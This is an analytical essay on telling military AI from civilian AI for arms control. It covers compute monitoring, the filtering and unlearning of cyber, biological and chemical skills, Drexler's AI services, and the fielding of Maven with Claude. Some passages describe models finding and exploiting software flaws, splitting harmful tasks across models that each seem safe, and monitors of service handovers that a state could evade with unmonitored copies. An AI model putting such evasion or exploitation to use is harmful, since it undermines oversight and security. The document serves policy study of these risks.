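| Model capability | Generality, expertise in sensitive fields, uncertainty about abilities | Falls as any of these increases |
| System | Software | Medium |
| | Information environment | Medium |
| | Military hardware | High |
| Deployment | Specialised civilian and military versions | Rises with specialisation |
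| | Spillover of civilian advances into military ones | Falls with spillover |

Algorithms are the least useful for telling military AI from civilian AI, because their broad principles are common knowledge and developers guard the details. Data is slightly more useful. The huge collections that developers use for pre-training give little indication of purpose, but a fine-tuning set full of satellite images of missile launchers would be strong evidence of military use if an inspector could see it.

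Compute is the most promising input to monitor. Only one company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and it has few customers. Training a leading model also uses so much power and gives off so much heat that satellites and other sensors may detect it. Such detection can reveal that someone is training a large model, but not who the model is for. Durability and security matter more than speed in battlefield chips, so armed forces often use older designs. But intelligence analysis and weapons research can use ordinary data-centre chips.

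The more a model can do, the harder it is to tell whether its purpose is military or civilian. Software that only drives cars can be misused in a limited number of ways, but a model that can make long-term plans is useful to both a company and a general staff. Outsiders may not know what a model can do until someone tests it, and armed forces tend to test in secret.

It is much easier to tell what weapons hardware is for. In 2009 Vladimir Putin welcomed an American plan to deploy the Aegis missile-defence system against Iran, because Aegis could do little against Russia's long-range missiles. Hickey worries that more general software could weaken such reassurance by letting one system handle more kinds of target. But Aegis would still need different hardware to intercept longer-range missiles. The high rating therefore comes from the launcher and the interceptor, and is little evidence about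 the AI inside.

AI could make military use of a technology easier or harder to tell from civilian use. It makes forgeries easy to produce, but it also helps analysts examine satellite images, radio signals and text together, and a forger would have to make all of them agree.

For deployment, Hickey proposes a conversion rate, which is the percentage by which an advance raises military capability divided by the percentage by which it raises civilian capability. An advance that raises civilian capability by 20 percent has a rate of 0.1 if it raises military capability by 2 percent, and 0.9 if it raises military capability by 18 percent. If the rate were near 1, a rival would have almost as much reason to fear a civilian advance as a military one. The two capabilities have no common unit, so the rate is more a way of thinking than a measurement. In 2024 Hickey judged the rate to be low because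 models were too unreliable for many military settings, and expected it to rise as they improved.

Hickey rates inputs as the least threatening stage and the one where military use is hardest to tell from civilian use. Finished weapons are easy to identify, but by then a rival has less time to respond. He considers limits on weapons platforms more workable than limits on the models themselves, and they would let states keep the economic benefits of AI. However, he admits that inspectors would struggle to confirm which model a platform runs, since its owner can change the software. He also suggests prohibiting models with certain high-risk abilities, such as self-replication.

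### Is control of military AI doomed?

Vaynman and Volpe concluded in 2023 that AI belongs in the dead zone and that attempts to control it would face insurmountable problems. Any sign of military purpose would lie deep in the code, and letting inspectors read that code might expose a state's other forces and its companies' products. They thought limits on behaviour were more promising than limits on capability.

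The prediction goes beyond Vaynman and Volpe's data, which cover only weapons and weapon platforms. They left out components, enabling technologies, support systems and means of production. A language model that speeds up research or plans supply routes is an enabling technology. The exclusions also include semiconductors and high-performance computers. In a quick scoring of the excluded technologies, Vaynman and Volpe rated both as highly integrated, with military uses that are hard to tell from civilian ones.

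The study rightly leaves out technologies that states had never seriously tried to limit, because counting the absence of treaties on them as a success for the theory would have overstated the effect of technology. For the same reason, that absence is little evidence of what would happen if governments did want to restrain AI.

Germany after the First World War offers one precedent for inspecting general-purpose production. Allied inspectors had to separate ordinary machinery from machinery for making arms in a country with about 7,000 factories. Many machines could serve either purpose, and the firm Rhein-Metall disguised its artillery production as railway work. The inspectors resorted to repeated surprise visits. Germany had to accept these because it had lost the war, but a nuclear-armed power would not have to.

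The data cover some military AI. Drones and cyber weapons are both in the dead zone, which directly supports the pessimistic forecast for them. Large computing clusters are less clear-cut. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places them between missile silos and biotechnology, because they are conspicuous industrial sites that can serve civilian and military users at once.

The scores can also change, as those for rockets and satellites did. Military AI might diverge from civilian AI for practical reasons, as missiles did from space rockets. Hickey notes that a drone needs fast spatial navigation on a small onboard chip, while an office assistant can rely on a distant data centre. He expects the models used in scientific research and weapons design to stay similar. Military use of AI may therefore become easier to distinguish from civilian use on the battlefield but remain hard to distinguish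 in the laboratory.

New equipment can make military use easier to tell from civilian use in some ways and harder in others. Metal 3D printers often carry sensors that record their operation, and a nuclear supplier could use these records to show that it had made only reactor parts. But the printers work from digital files, which a smuggler can email past export controls.

By 2025, Vaynman and Volpe were asking how states might deliberately change the traits that put AI in the "dead zone", where they had predicted arms control would fail. In their chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they still place AI there, but propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards to set military systems apart, such as verifiable watermarks, distinct hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies might join to charge governments a premium, to use state resources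 for compliance or to avoid losing access to lucrative markets.

The rocket case suggests that such standards would be hard to sustain. A state that left its missiles on open pads to pass them off as space rockets would have made them easier to destroy, but removing a watermark from a military model would not make the model less effective in battle. The cartel would therefore have to punish removal itself, and to catch offenders it would need a way to check unmarked models. A standard based on distinct hardware looks easier to sustain, provided that military models run badly on civilian chips.

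## Whether weapons-relevant skill can be separated from general skill

Vaynman and Volpe's proposed cartel would mark military AI so that outsiders could recognise it. A developer could also try to build a civilian model that is bad at military work. Converting it to military use would take longer, because the armed forces would have to add the skill it lacked, and rivals would have less reason to fear its spread through the economy. Whether anyone can build such a model depends on how much military skill a model acquires along with the skills that civilian customers pay for.

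### Fixing a flaw and exploiting it

Weapons-relevant and general skill overlap most in computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an outsider make it misbehave, and an exploit is a working method of using that flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* points out that an attacker has to both find the vulnerability and build the exploit. A defender also has to find vulnerabilities, and often wants an exploit because a demonstration is the surest proof that a flaw is real.

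The American company Anthropic encountered this overlap with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model announced in April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model was used to search widely used software for vulnerabilities. It read the code, guessed where a vulnerability might be and ran the program to test the guess. If it found one, it wrote a report that included a demonstration exploit. Up to that point, a team repairing the software and an intelligence service would want the same work done. The model could find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser.

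Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to exploit software vulnerabilities. They attribute the ability to "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", which also made the model better at patching. A month earlier, Anthropic had described its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Given flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits. So Anthropic briefly had a model that was good at defence and poor at attack, but only because the model wasn't yet good enough to do both.

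Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also found that Mythos Preview was a step up from earlier models. It could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to and gave it access. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

Anthropic's account leaves open the possibility that a model's hacking skill depends on training material that a developer could remove. Training data drawn from much of the public internet includes a lot about hacking, even if nobody set out to teach the model to hack.

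Anthropic instead restricted access to Mythos Preview, giving it first to selected companies and open-source developers. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's ability to build complete attack chains as one of the main reasons. Restricting access may keep the model from criminals, but it does little to reassure a rival state, because the rival is worried about what the United States itself could do with the model.

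### Codebreaking from general mathematics

In July 2026 Anthropic reported a result for which there was no obvious hacking material to remove. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which is a method of proving that a message or website is authentic. HAWK's designers built it to withstand quantum computers. They included researchers at Leiden and at the Dutch institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000.

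HAWK's security rests on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would allow an attack if someone could find it efficiently. They didn't know whether anyone could find one in HAWK's lattice until Mythos Preview found one. For the smallest version of HAWK, this reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, but restoring their intended security would require doubling the size of the keys, which would remove much of HAWK's appeal.

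The one researcher who worked with the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattice cryptography, and mostly advised it on managing the project. The model relied on published papers, mathematical reasoning and computer experiments. Anthropic compares the result with AI models' recent proofs of open problems in pure mathematics, and regards it as the same ability applied to cryptography.

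Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack put no one's data at risk, and the standards contest exists to find such flaws early. But an intelligence service could use the same ability to attack a cipher that a rival does use, and keep the result secret. A developer could remove this skill only by making the model worse at mathematics, which scientists and engineers would be unlikely to accept.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

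The Chinese company Moonshot AI came close to running a controlled experiment on removing hacking skill. In October 2026 it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot saw the model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities rise steadily during the later stages of training. The company traced the rise to security-related text in the data for mid-training (the stage after the main pre-training) and to a set of security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model improves through trial and reward.

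Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company said it did not want its open weights to advance the limits of cyber capability.

Moonshot measured the effect of the removal with its own test. The model receives a program, its source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed vulnerability, and has three attempts to make the program run code that the model supplies. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained without the removal solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, while the released version solved 81 percent. The predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 percent. DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7 percent, according to Moonshot, so users could get some of the missing skill there.

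The score rose by about 48 points over K3, and it would have risen by about 57 without the removal, so removing the material prevented roughly a sixth of the gain. That figure may understate the effect, because the score without the removal, 90.5 percent, is close to the ceiling. The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model could not solve, from 9.5 to 19 percent. Allowing three attempts also hides some unreliability. If the attempts were independent, the removal would have lowered the success rate on a single attempt from about 54 percent to about 43 percent. Even so, the released model is far better at exploiting software than K3 was.

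General coding practice may have supplied most of the gain, or Moonshot's filter may have missed a good deal of security material. The scores don't show which explanation is right. The filtered model also had some knowledge of security from the start. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more training on top, so it kept whatever K3 had learned in pre-training. Filtering the pre-training data as well might have a larger effect.

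K3 is also an awkward baseline, because if its hacking skill lagged behind its general skill, part of the later jump was catching up. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint British and American assessment in which K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, although it set a new high for open-weight models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the reason may be distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. On Moonshot's own test of long coding projects, the score rose only from about 56 to 61 percent between the two models. Points on different tests aren't comparable, but the pattern resembles the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, where exploitation improved suddenly.

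Outside testers also found the filtered model strong. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model roughly matched Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, on three new simulated networks. Neither model completed the hardest network. In July, the institute had estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on offensive cyber tasks, and its later results suggest that this gap has broadly held. Moonshot's filtering has therefore not obviously set open models back.

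Because Moonshot trained both versions, a rival government would also worry about who has access to the stronger one. Anyone can download the weaker one and measure its skill, but that wouldn't help the government find out. The same would be true if an American company released a filtered model and kept the original.

### Biology and chemistry

Removing weapons-relevant skill has worked better in biology, because more of the danger depends on specialised facts that most users never need. But the skills still overlap. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that a system that helps a researcher analyse biological data may also lower the barriers to harmful experiments.

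O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether developers could keep such facts out of a model from the start. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, removing documents on biological threats from the training data for some. The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models given existing safeguards after training.

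The models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. This weakness matters more for states' fear of each other than for terrorism. A lone attacker may not know what to look for, but a government with its own weapons laboratories already has the facts and would want a civilian model to help it reason about them.

Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, did this to a model with 7 billion parameters. Its score on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology fell from about 64 percent to 31 percent, where guessing would give 25, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only about a point. Within that broad test, the model kept its general biology but lost introductory virology, which would matter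 to a vaccine maker but not to a law firm.

Newer methods also remove too much. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) set aside part of a model's network, let documents labelled as biology change only that part, and then deleted the part. The method coped better with mislabelled documents than ordinary filtering did, and the deleted knowledge took seven times as many training steps to restore as it did after a standard unlearning method. But the experiment used a small model trained on Wikipedia, and it removed biology as a whole. A developer could also keep the reserved part for chosen users, so one training run would produce both a restricted model and a full one.

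There is less evidence for chemistry. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered out text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. The model's accuracy on questions about harmful knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, losing a third of its margin over guessing. Its general abilities held up.

Weapons-relevant skill is harder to separate from general skill in models that design molecules. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), cites an experiment showing that generative AI could design new toxic molecules. A company developing medicines needs to predict toxicity to avoid poisoning patients, so removing that knowledge from a model would make it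 worse for this civilian use.

### Why facts may be easier to remove than reasoning

A specialised fact tends to appear in a small number of documents, so a filter can look for them. If the fact came from an experiment, a model trained without the result usually cannot infer it from other text. A filter cannot remove reasoning skill in the same way, because a model learns it from repair manuals, proofs, court judgments and ordinary computer programs, and removing all of these would not leave a useful product.

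One of Mythos Preview's discoveries shows how ordinary the reasoning can be. Carlini and colleagues describe a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. One step in the program seemed unreachable because a number would have to be both below one limit and above another. The model found that the number could overflow the space the computer allotted to it and so pass both checks. A programmer needs the same kind of reasoning to find out why a payroll system crashes.

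This explanation fits the results, but the experiments differ in other ways. The biology studies used small models and mostly asked multiple-choice questions, while Moonshot tested a model of nearly 3 trillion parameters on long practical tasks. Moonshot also filtered only the later stages of training. A fair comparison would apply the same filter to both subjects in the same model and test both with practical tasks. The advantage in biology may shrink as models get better at inferring missing facts from related ones.

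### Stronger defence and a rival's doubts

The same skill with code that alarms a rival could also help protect it, by helping to prove that its software is secure. A machine-checked proof covers every input within stated limits, while ordinary testing covers only some inputs. Such proofs have taken experts a long time. The one for seL4, a single operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years. The limits of each proof also matter, because a proof that rules out memory errors when a program runs one task at a time may not hold when it runs several at once.

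Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* reports that Mozilla, with help from Mythos Preview, added 271 fixes to Firefox's April 2026 release, more than 20 times its monthly average. Because anyone can use Firefox, these fixes protect Chinese users as well as American ones. They also serve somewhat as a signal of peaceful intent. A state that publishes a fix gives up the chance to attack through that flaw, and a state planning attacks would lose more by doing so than a peaceful one.

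A rival can count only the flaws a state has disclosed. Suppose a state finds 1,000 serious vulnerabilities in software that both countries use and reports 990 of them. The ten it keeps secret may be enough for a damaging attack.

Slow patching causes a similar problem even when the finder is honest. Carlini and colleagues reported in April 2026 that software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found. The delay came partly from careful checking and reporting, but while it lasted, Anthropic knew about thousands of unrepaired flaws. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* warns that repair may keep lagging behind discovery.

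Good defences can look threatening. A state whose networks are hard to break into has less to fear from retaliation, so it can attack at lower risk. Its rival may see a large programme to prove software secure as preparation for a conflict, especially if the programme covers military systems and the state keeps the proofs secret. Publishing proofs for software that both states use is more reassuring, because the rival gets the same protection.

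### Which skills are easiest to separate

The table ranks five kinds of skill from most to least separable. The order of the last two is a judgement, since nobody has shown how to remove either and keep a useful general-purpose model.

| Skill | What a developer would have to remove | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised knowledge of biological and chemical weapons | Rare facts in documents that a filter can find | Filtering biological facts worked well in small models at little general cost; evidence for chemistry is thinner |
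| Virology, toxicology and molecular design | Knowledge that medicine also needs | Unlearning removed introductory virology along with the hazardous material |
| Exploiting software | Security text and exercises, and probably some coding skill | Moonshot's removal cut the score from 90.5 to 81 percent |
| Codebreaking | Mathematical reasoning | The HAWK attack came from general ability and published papers |
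| General research and planning | Most of what customers pay for | No separation in sight |

For states that fear each other's economies, the entries at the bottom of this table are the most worrying. Boulanin and colleagues describe a frequently discussed scenario in which the countries best placed to use advanced AI could make much faster progress in science and technology, and would probably use that progress to develop or modernise their arsenals. A model trained on data with every weapons document removed could still help an arms manufacturer's engineers with materials, software and production schedules.

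Features of finished products can be just as hard to separate. The SIPRI study gives the example of DJI, the leading maker of commercial drones, which opposes any military use of its products. Armed forces have still used them on a massive scale in Ukraine. Civilian drones increasingly navigate by themselves and track people and objects. Soldiers can use the same tracking that photographers use to film a moving cyclist, so DJI couldn't remove it without making its drones worse for photographers.

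## Combining narrow AI services into military systems

Developers have struggled to remove military skills from general models, but they could also build narrow models. A network that only reads parcel labels, for example, has no codebreaking skill to remove. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that even very advanced AI could consist of bounded systems like this one, which users combine as needed.

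Drexler pictured advanced AI as a collection of services, while many writers on AI safety at the time pictured a single machine with its own aims that would rewrite itself to become ever more capable. A service performs a task for a client within limits on time and resources, and then stops. One of his main examples is translation, where the task ends once the system has translated the text, even if it holds a great deal of knowledge about history or chemistry. He called the full range comprehensive AI services. It would include developing new services, so the collection could match the breadth of a general-purpose machine even if no single part was general.

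Large AI services use smaller ones. In Drexler's sketch of an engineering service, one component discusses with the client what to build, another turns the answer into a technical specification, and a third proposes designs, simulates them and scores the results. The service stores its designs in a library so that later projects can reuse them. Drexler expected real components to be more specialised, since designing a chip has little in common with designing an airframe.

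### Why a rival might find services reassuring

An inspector can test a service against its stated task. Drexler argues that a service will reliably lack skills far from that task. A vision system, for example, will not prove theorems, because developers under pressure to cut costs have no reason to pay for a skill the task doesn't need. A service also cannot pass on information it never received. An inspector could therefore learn a good deal from a service's inputs, training and connections, even if nobody could interpret the numbers inside it.

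Drexler was mainly addressing the fear that AI would act on its own aims, but he says in the preface that his account draws attention to "what humans might choose to do with their capabilities", which is what worries a rival government. His list of likely services includes computer hacking and military strategy alongside translation and aircraft design. He also observes that one person's service may be another's threat, and gives military security as an example.

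### Four services, two uses

A company that delivers parcels by small drone across a large country depends on four ordinary services, all of which would also be useful to a military drone force.

| Service | Use in parcel delivery | Use in a drone force | What the armed forces would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Finding landing spots, wires and people | Finding vehicles and positions | The training images |
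| Route planning | Avoiding storms and closed airspace | Avoiding air defences | The map of places to avoid |
| Fleet scheduling | Matching drones to parcels and charging points | Matching drones to missions and bases | The priorities and acceptable losses |
| Simulation-based design | Lighter airframes that carry more and fly further | The same | The payload and operating conditions |

The route planner, for instance, looks for the path with the lowest total penalty across a map on which some areas carry a penalty for entry. The calculation is the same whether the penalty represents hail or radar. An inspector who read every line of code in the planner and the other three services would find nothing military. The services become military through the way they are combined, the data users feed them and the hardware they control.

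Drexler notes that a vision system doesn't need to know whether it is helping to steer a vehicle. He treats this as a safety feature, because a system without that information has less to build a harmful plan from. But it also deprives an inspector of evidence, who cannot learn what a component is for by examining it if it contains no trace of its purpose.

Finding all four services is therefore weak evidence of a state's intentions. Suppose, as in the earlier data-centre example, that each is 95 percent likely to be found in a state seeking military dominance and 90 percent likely in any other. Even if the four findings were independent, they would raise a 20 percent suspicion only to about 24 percent, and they aren't independent, because any large drone-delivery company would want all four services.

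The civilian fleet can also supply experience. Drexler uses self-driving cars as an example of machines pooling what they learn. A thousand vehicles gather experience a thousand times as fast as one, and each new vehicle downloads the resulting skill. If the parcel company flies 50,000 drones for six hours a day, it collects 300,000 flight hours daily. An air force that flew 500 training drones for an hour a day would need 600 days to match that. The company's data would cover gusts, power lines and failing batteries, but the air force would still have to learn about jamming and enemy fire for itself.

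Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) that checking models one at a time can miss what they do together, because people can accomplish harmful tasks by dividing them among models that each seem safe alone. Later researchers have looked for ways to spot such a task from the whole series of requests.

Inspectors could examine 50 AI services in 50 visits, but those services can form more than a million billion different sets. Nearly all of these sets are useless, and inspectors need to examine only the ones that someone has assembled. To find those, they need to know how the owner uses the services, which a catalogue of the services won't show.

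### A service that designs new services

The catalogue may also be out of date within days. Drexler compares services to tiles that each cover some of the possible tasks. When a client's task falls in a gap, a development service can adapt the nearest existing service or train a new one. The first use is slow and requires data and compute, but later uses require few resources.

A state with such a development service can keep the parcel version of an image recogniser, store suitable pictures somewhere else and order the military version only when it wants one, so inspectors would have no military recogniser to find before then. Drexler also expects some services to specialise in coordinating others, so the state could order the combination as well. The development service matters more to a rival than anything in the catalogue, and it also has the strongest civilian justification, because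 every industry would use it.

Ordering the software would not immediately produce a usable force, because the armed forces would still have to test it and fit it to their equipment. The rival's warning time depends on how long that takes.

### Traces of the combination

Outsiders may notice the work of converting civilian AI to military use. Hickey lists four costs of conversion: research for the particular application, joining the model to military hardware, testing it in military settings and making it compatible with existing defence systems. These would usually require contracts, specialists and test sites. Some of the activity would also be unusual for a civilian business. A parcel company, for example, has no obvious reason to fly its drones through heavy jamming or to collect thousands of pictures of camouflaged vehicles.

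Purchases can also reveal a military programme. If the company delivers a million parcels a day and each drone makes 20 deliveries a day, it needs 50,000 drones plus some spares. An order for 200,000 would need explaining. But the company has a commercial reason to buy the first 50,000, and a government could still requisition those in a war.

Military hardware is often distinctive whatever software it runs. Delivery companies don't need ballistic missiles or submarines, so a rival can watch for these without knowing which AI services helped design them. Parcel drones are much harder to classify, because a small drone that can carry a package can also carry a weapon of the same weight.

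Combining AI services into military systems may leave fewer traces as AI advances. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on two years of Drexler's essays, predicts that AI will speed up every stage from design to deployment and will often remove bottlenecks that seem binding, partly by bypassing inflexible organisations. If that is right, a small team might be able to carry out a conversion that now takes hundreds of engineers and a series of contracts. The team would still need aircraft and somewhere to fly them, so hardware and test flights should remain useful evidence for longer than hiring and contracts.

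### Are services easier to read than one general model?

A rival can infer the purpose of a single narrow service more easily than that of a general model, because the service has fewer possible uses. But a full collection of services can do whatever a general model can, so a rival learns as little from knowing that a state owns the collection as from knowing that it owns a general model.

Services do have an advantage when someone can watch them in use. They pass work to one another, and a monitor can record each handover. Drexler suggests these records could reveal what a system is working on even if nobody understands how each part works, and he calls this "a kind of 'mind reading'". A system that organises food production would naturally call on services for preparing and delivering food. If it called on a service for making nerve poisons, the monitor could raise an alarm. A general model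 can do all the steps inside one network, which hides how it has divided up the task.

The parcel company is a harder case than the food producer, because a drone force would use the same four services, perhaps in the same order. To tell the two apart, the records would have to show which map the planner used and which images the recogniser was trained on. Records that detailed would expose the company's customers and routes, which brings back the disclosure problem. A state could also copy the services onto unmonitored computers.

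So narrow AI services are easier to identify as economic or military if an inspector can see complete records of their use, but not if an analyst has only satellite pictures of a data centre.

Current systems mix the two designs. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* says that systems made of several components have become dominant, and many of them include a general model that directs specialised tools. Drexler wrote in his essay series *AI Prospects* in June 2025 that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". Monitors could record such a model's calls to its tools, but they would learn less about the work it did itself. A state that wanted to avoid attention could have the general model do more of the work itself.

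### Drexler's security proposals

Drexler proposed in 2019 to concentrate on physical threats. AI systems would compete to design attacks and defences in simulations biased in the attackers' favour. States would then deploy the winning defences in advance and in ample numbers. Continuing surveillance would establish a reliable upper limit on the physical harm that any untrusted party could do. An inspector can count airframes, explosives and launchers without having to decide whether a route planner is meant for military or economic use. Drexler described the proposal as an abstract sketch and left open how states would reach such an arrangement.

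His later essays rely on the scale of production. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* calls the idea of "defense-dominant technologies" misleading because it assumes that attackers and defenders deploy roughly similar amounts. Even if it takes three interceptors to stop one attacking drone, which makes attack look like the better investment, a state with 10,000 interceptors could stop more than 3,000 drones and would be safe from a rival limited to 1,000. The argument depends on that limit, since a rival with the same factories could build more drones.

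*Coercive Cooperation* therefore adds that the weapons should be precisely constrained and open to verification. An interceptor with a range of 30 kilometres, based 200 kilometres from the border, would qualify because it could not reach the rival's territory from there. Inspectors could check its fuel, size and location without reading its code, but they would also have to make sure nobody moved it.

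Drexler recommends structured transparency, the subject of a July 2024 essay, for information that inspectors cannot get by counting. It means revealing specific facts while protecting everything else. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* lists tools such as automatic redaction, filters and rate limits on queries, fixed periods of access, and permissions that several parties must grant together. AI could also search records for suspicious patterns, under agreed rules about what it may report.

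At the parcel company, inspectors might ask whether anyone had run the route planner with a map of foreign radar sites. They would receive only a yes or no, without seeing customers' addresses. This would ease the disclosure problem for systems the host had declared, but it would not address undeclared copies, and each side would have to trust the software that produced the answer. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* accepts that checking supply chains might seem to require inspection equipment that has already been checked, but argues that states could build up confidence from an imperfect start.

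A more serious difficulty is that defensive drones come from the same four services as offensive ones. An interceptor has to recognise its target and plan a route to it, and a state needs scheduling and design services to field interceptors in large numbers. *Coercive Cooperation* relies on "extensive technological continuity" between offensive and defensive systems to let arms makers redirect their investments to defence. The same continuity would let them return to offence. The interceptors already in place may be limited to 30 kilometres, but the factory could build the next batch to fly 500.

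Verification would therefore have to cover factories and design work as well as deployed weapons, and keep up with changes in all three. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* suggests that changes in military posture might take years, or only months in the fastest realistic scenarios, in which case a yearly inspection could miss them.

*Coercive Cooperation* also argues that if a rival understands that mutual security is feasible and still rejects an offer of it, the refusal signals potential hostile intent. But the essay also says that military institutions are organised around winning and that governments fear an adversary will exploit any move towards cooperation, and a peaceful government might refuse for either reason.

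Suppose that 90 percent of hostile governments and 60 percent of peaceful ones would refuse. If the initial chance that a government was hostile were 20 percent, a refusal would raise it to only about 27 percent. Acceptance would be more informative, lowering it to about 6 percent, but only if the terms were demanding enough to stop most hostile governments from accepting and then cheating.

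## The distance between a capable model and a fielded force

A government that had the parcel company's four services and wanted a drone force would still have to connect the software to sensors and weapons, test it, build aircraft in large numbers and teach people to use them. A rival that notices this work can prepare, so how long each step takes and how visible it is matter as much as the quality of the model.

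The American armed forces provide the best-documented case. In 2017 the Pentagon founded Project Maven, which at first used image recognition to find objects in drone footage. Its best-known product is the Maven Smart System, a platform from the data company Palantir that puts intelligence from many sources on one map, suggests targets and weapons, and lets officers order strikes. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS, Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude to classified networks. US forces used Maven with Claude in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

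Project Maven was more than eight years old by then, but fielding Claude had taken only about 15 months. A rival should worry more about the shorter time, because Palantir and the armed forces had done most of the slow work before Claude was added and won't have to repeat all of it for the next model.

### From access to authority

A commercial model first has to reach the networks where armed forces keep their data. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over contract terms in early 2026, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said he couldn't easily switch on other models because classified systems take so much work to integrate. Even unclassified access can take months. In February, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for everyday work. Staff got access at the end of August, as Quiroz-Gutierrez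 reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (2026). Although AI can write some of the code that connects a model to these networks, it can't grant the security approval.

Outsiders can follow some of this through company announcements and may soon be able to follow it by satellite. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes Pentagon official James Mazol explaining that the department can't train a model on classified data in commercial data centres. It has asked Congress to fund government-owned data centres. A rival could identify those as military far more confidently than a site that Amazon or Google runs for thousands of customers.

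Adaptation is much faster once a general model is on the network. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that by April 2026, four months after GenAI.mil opened, defence staff had used it to build 100,000 agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps. AI shortens adaptation more than any other step, and outsiders see almost none of it. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* contrasts this with inspections under a Cold War treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Inspectors told the missiles apart by the neutrons they gave off, but model weights give off no such signal.

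Connecting Maven to sensors and weapons took up much of the project's eight years. By 2024 the version that US Central Command used in the Middle East drew on 179 data sources. Many military sensors use incompatible formats, and Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analysing it. With the data integrated, an Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell performed as well in exercises in 2023 and 2024 as an Iraq war cell of more than 2,000. Integration work is visible in budgets, and the Pentagon's request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system. AI coding tools could speed up integration, though CSIS found no public confirmation that anyone has used them on Maven.

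Testing has no fixed length, because a government in a hurry can cut it short. The Pentagon said in its January 2026 AI strategy that moving too slowly is riskier than deploying imperfectly aligned systems. Long use does not replace testing, either. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that the early use of military AI in Somalia had reduced harm to civilians. Foreign observers can watch live-fire exercises but not software trials. AI can run thousands of simulated battles, but these include only the enemy tactics that their designers thought of.

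Hardware production is the easiest step to see. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) notes that Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914 and was building 30,000 a year by 1918. No government could hide a change on that scale today. AI may help a rival design hardware and run factories, but the rival still has to build and supply those factories. Ammunition is also a constraint. American forces struck 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day, and the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, has asked whether its supply chains could sustain that pace for months or years.

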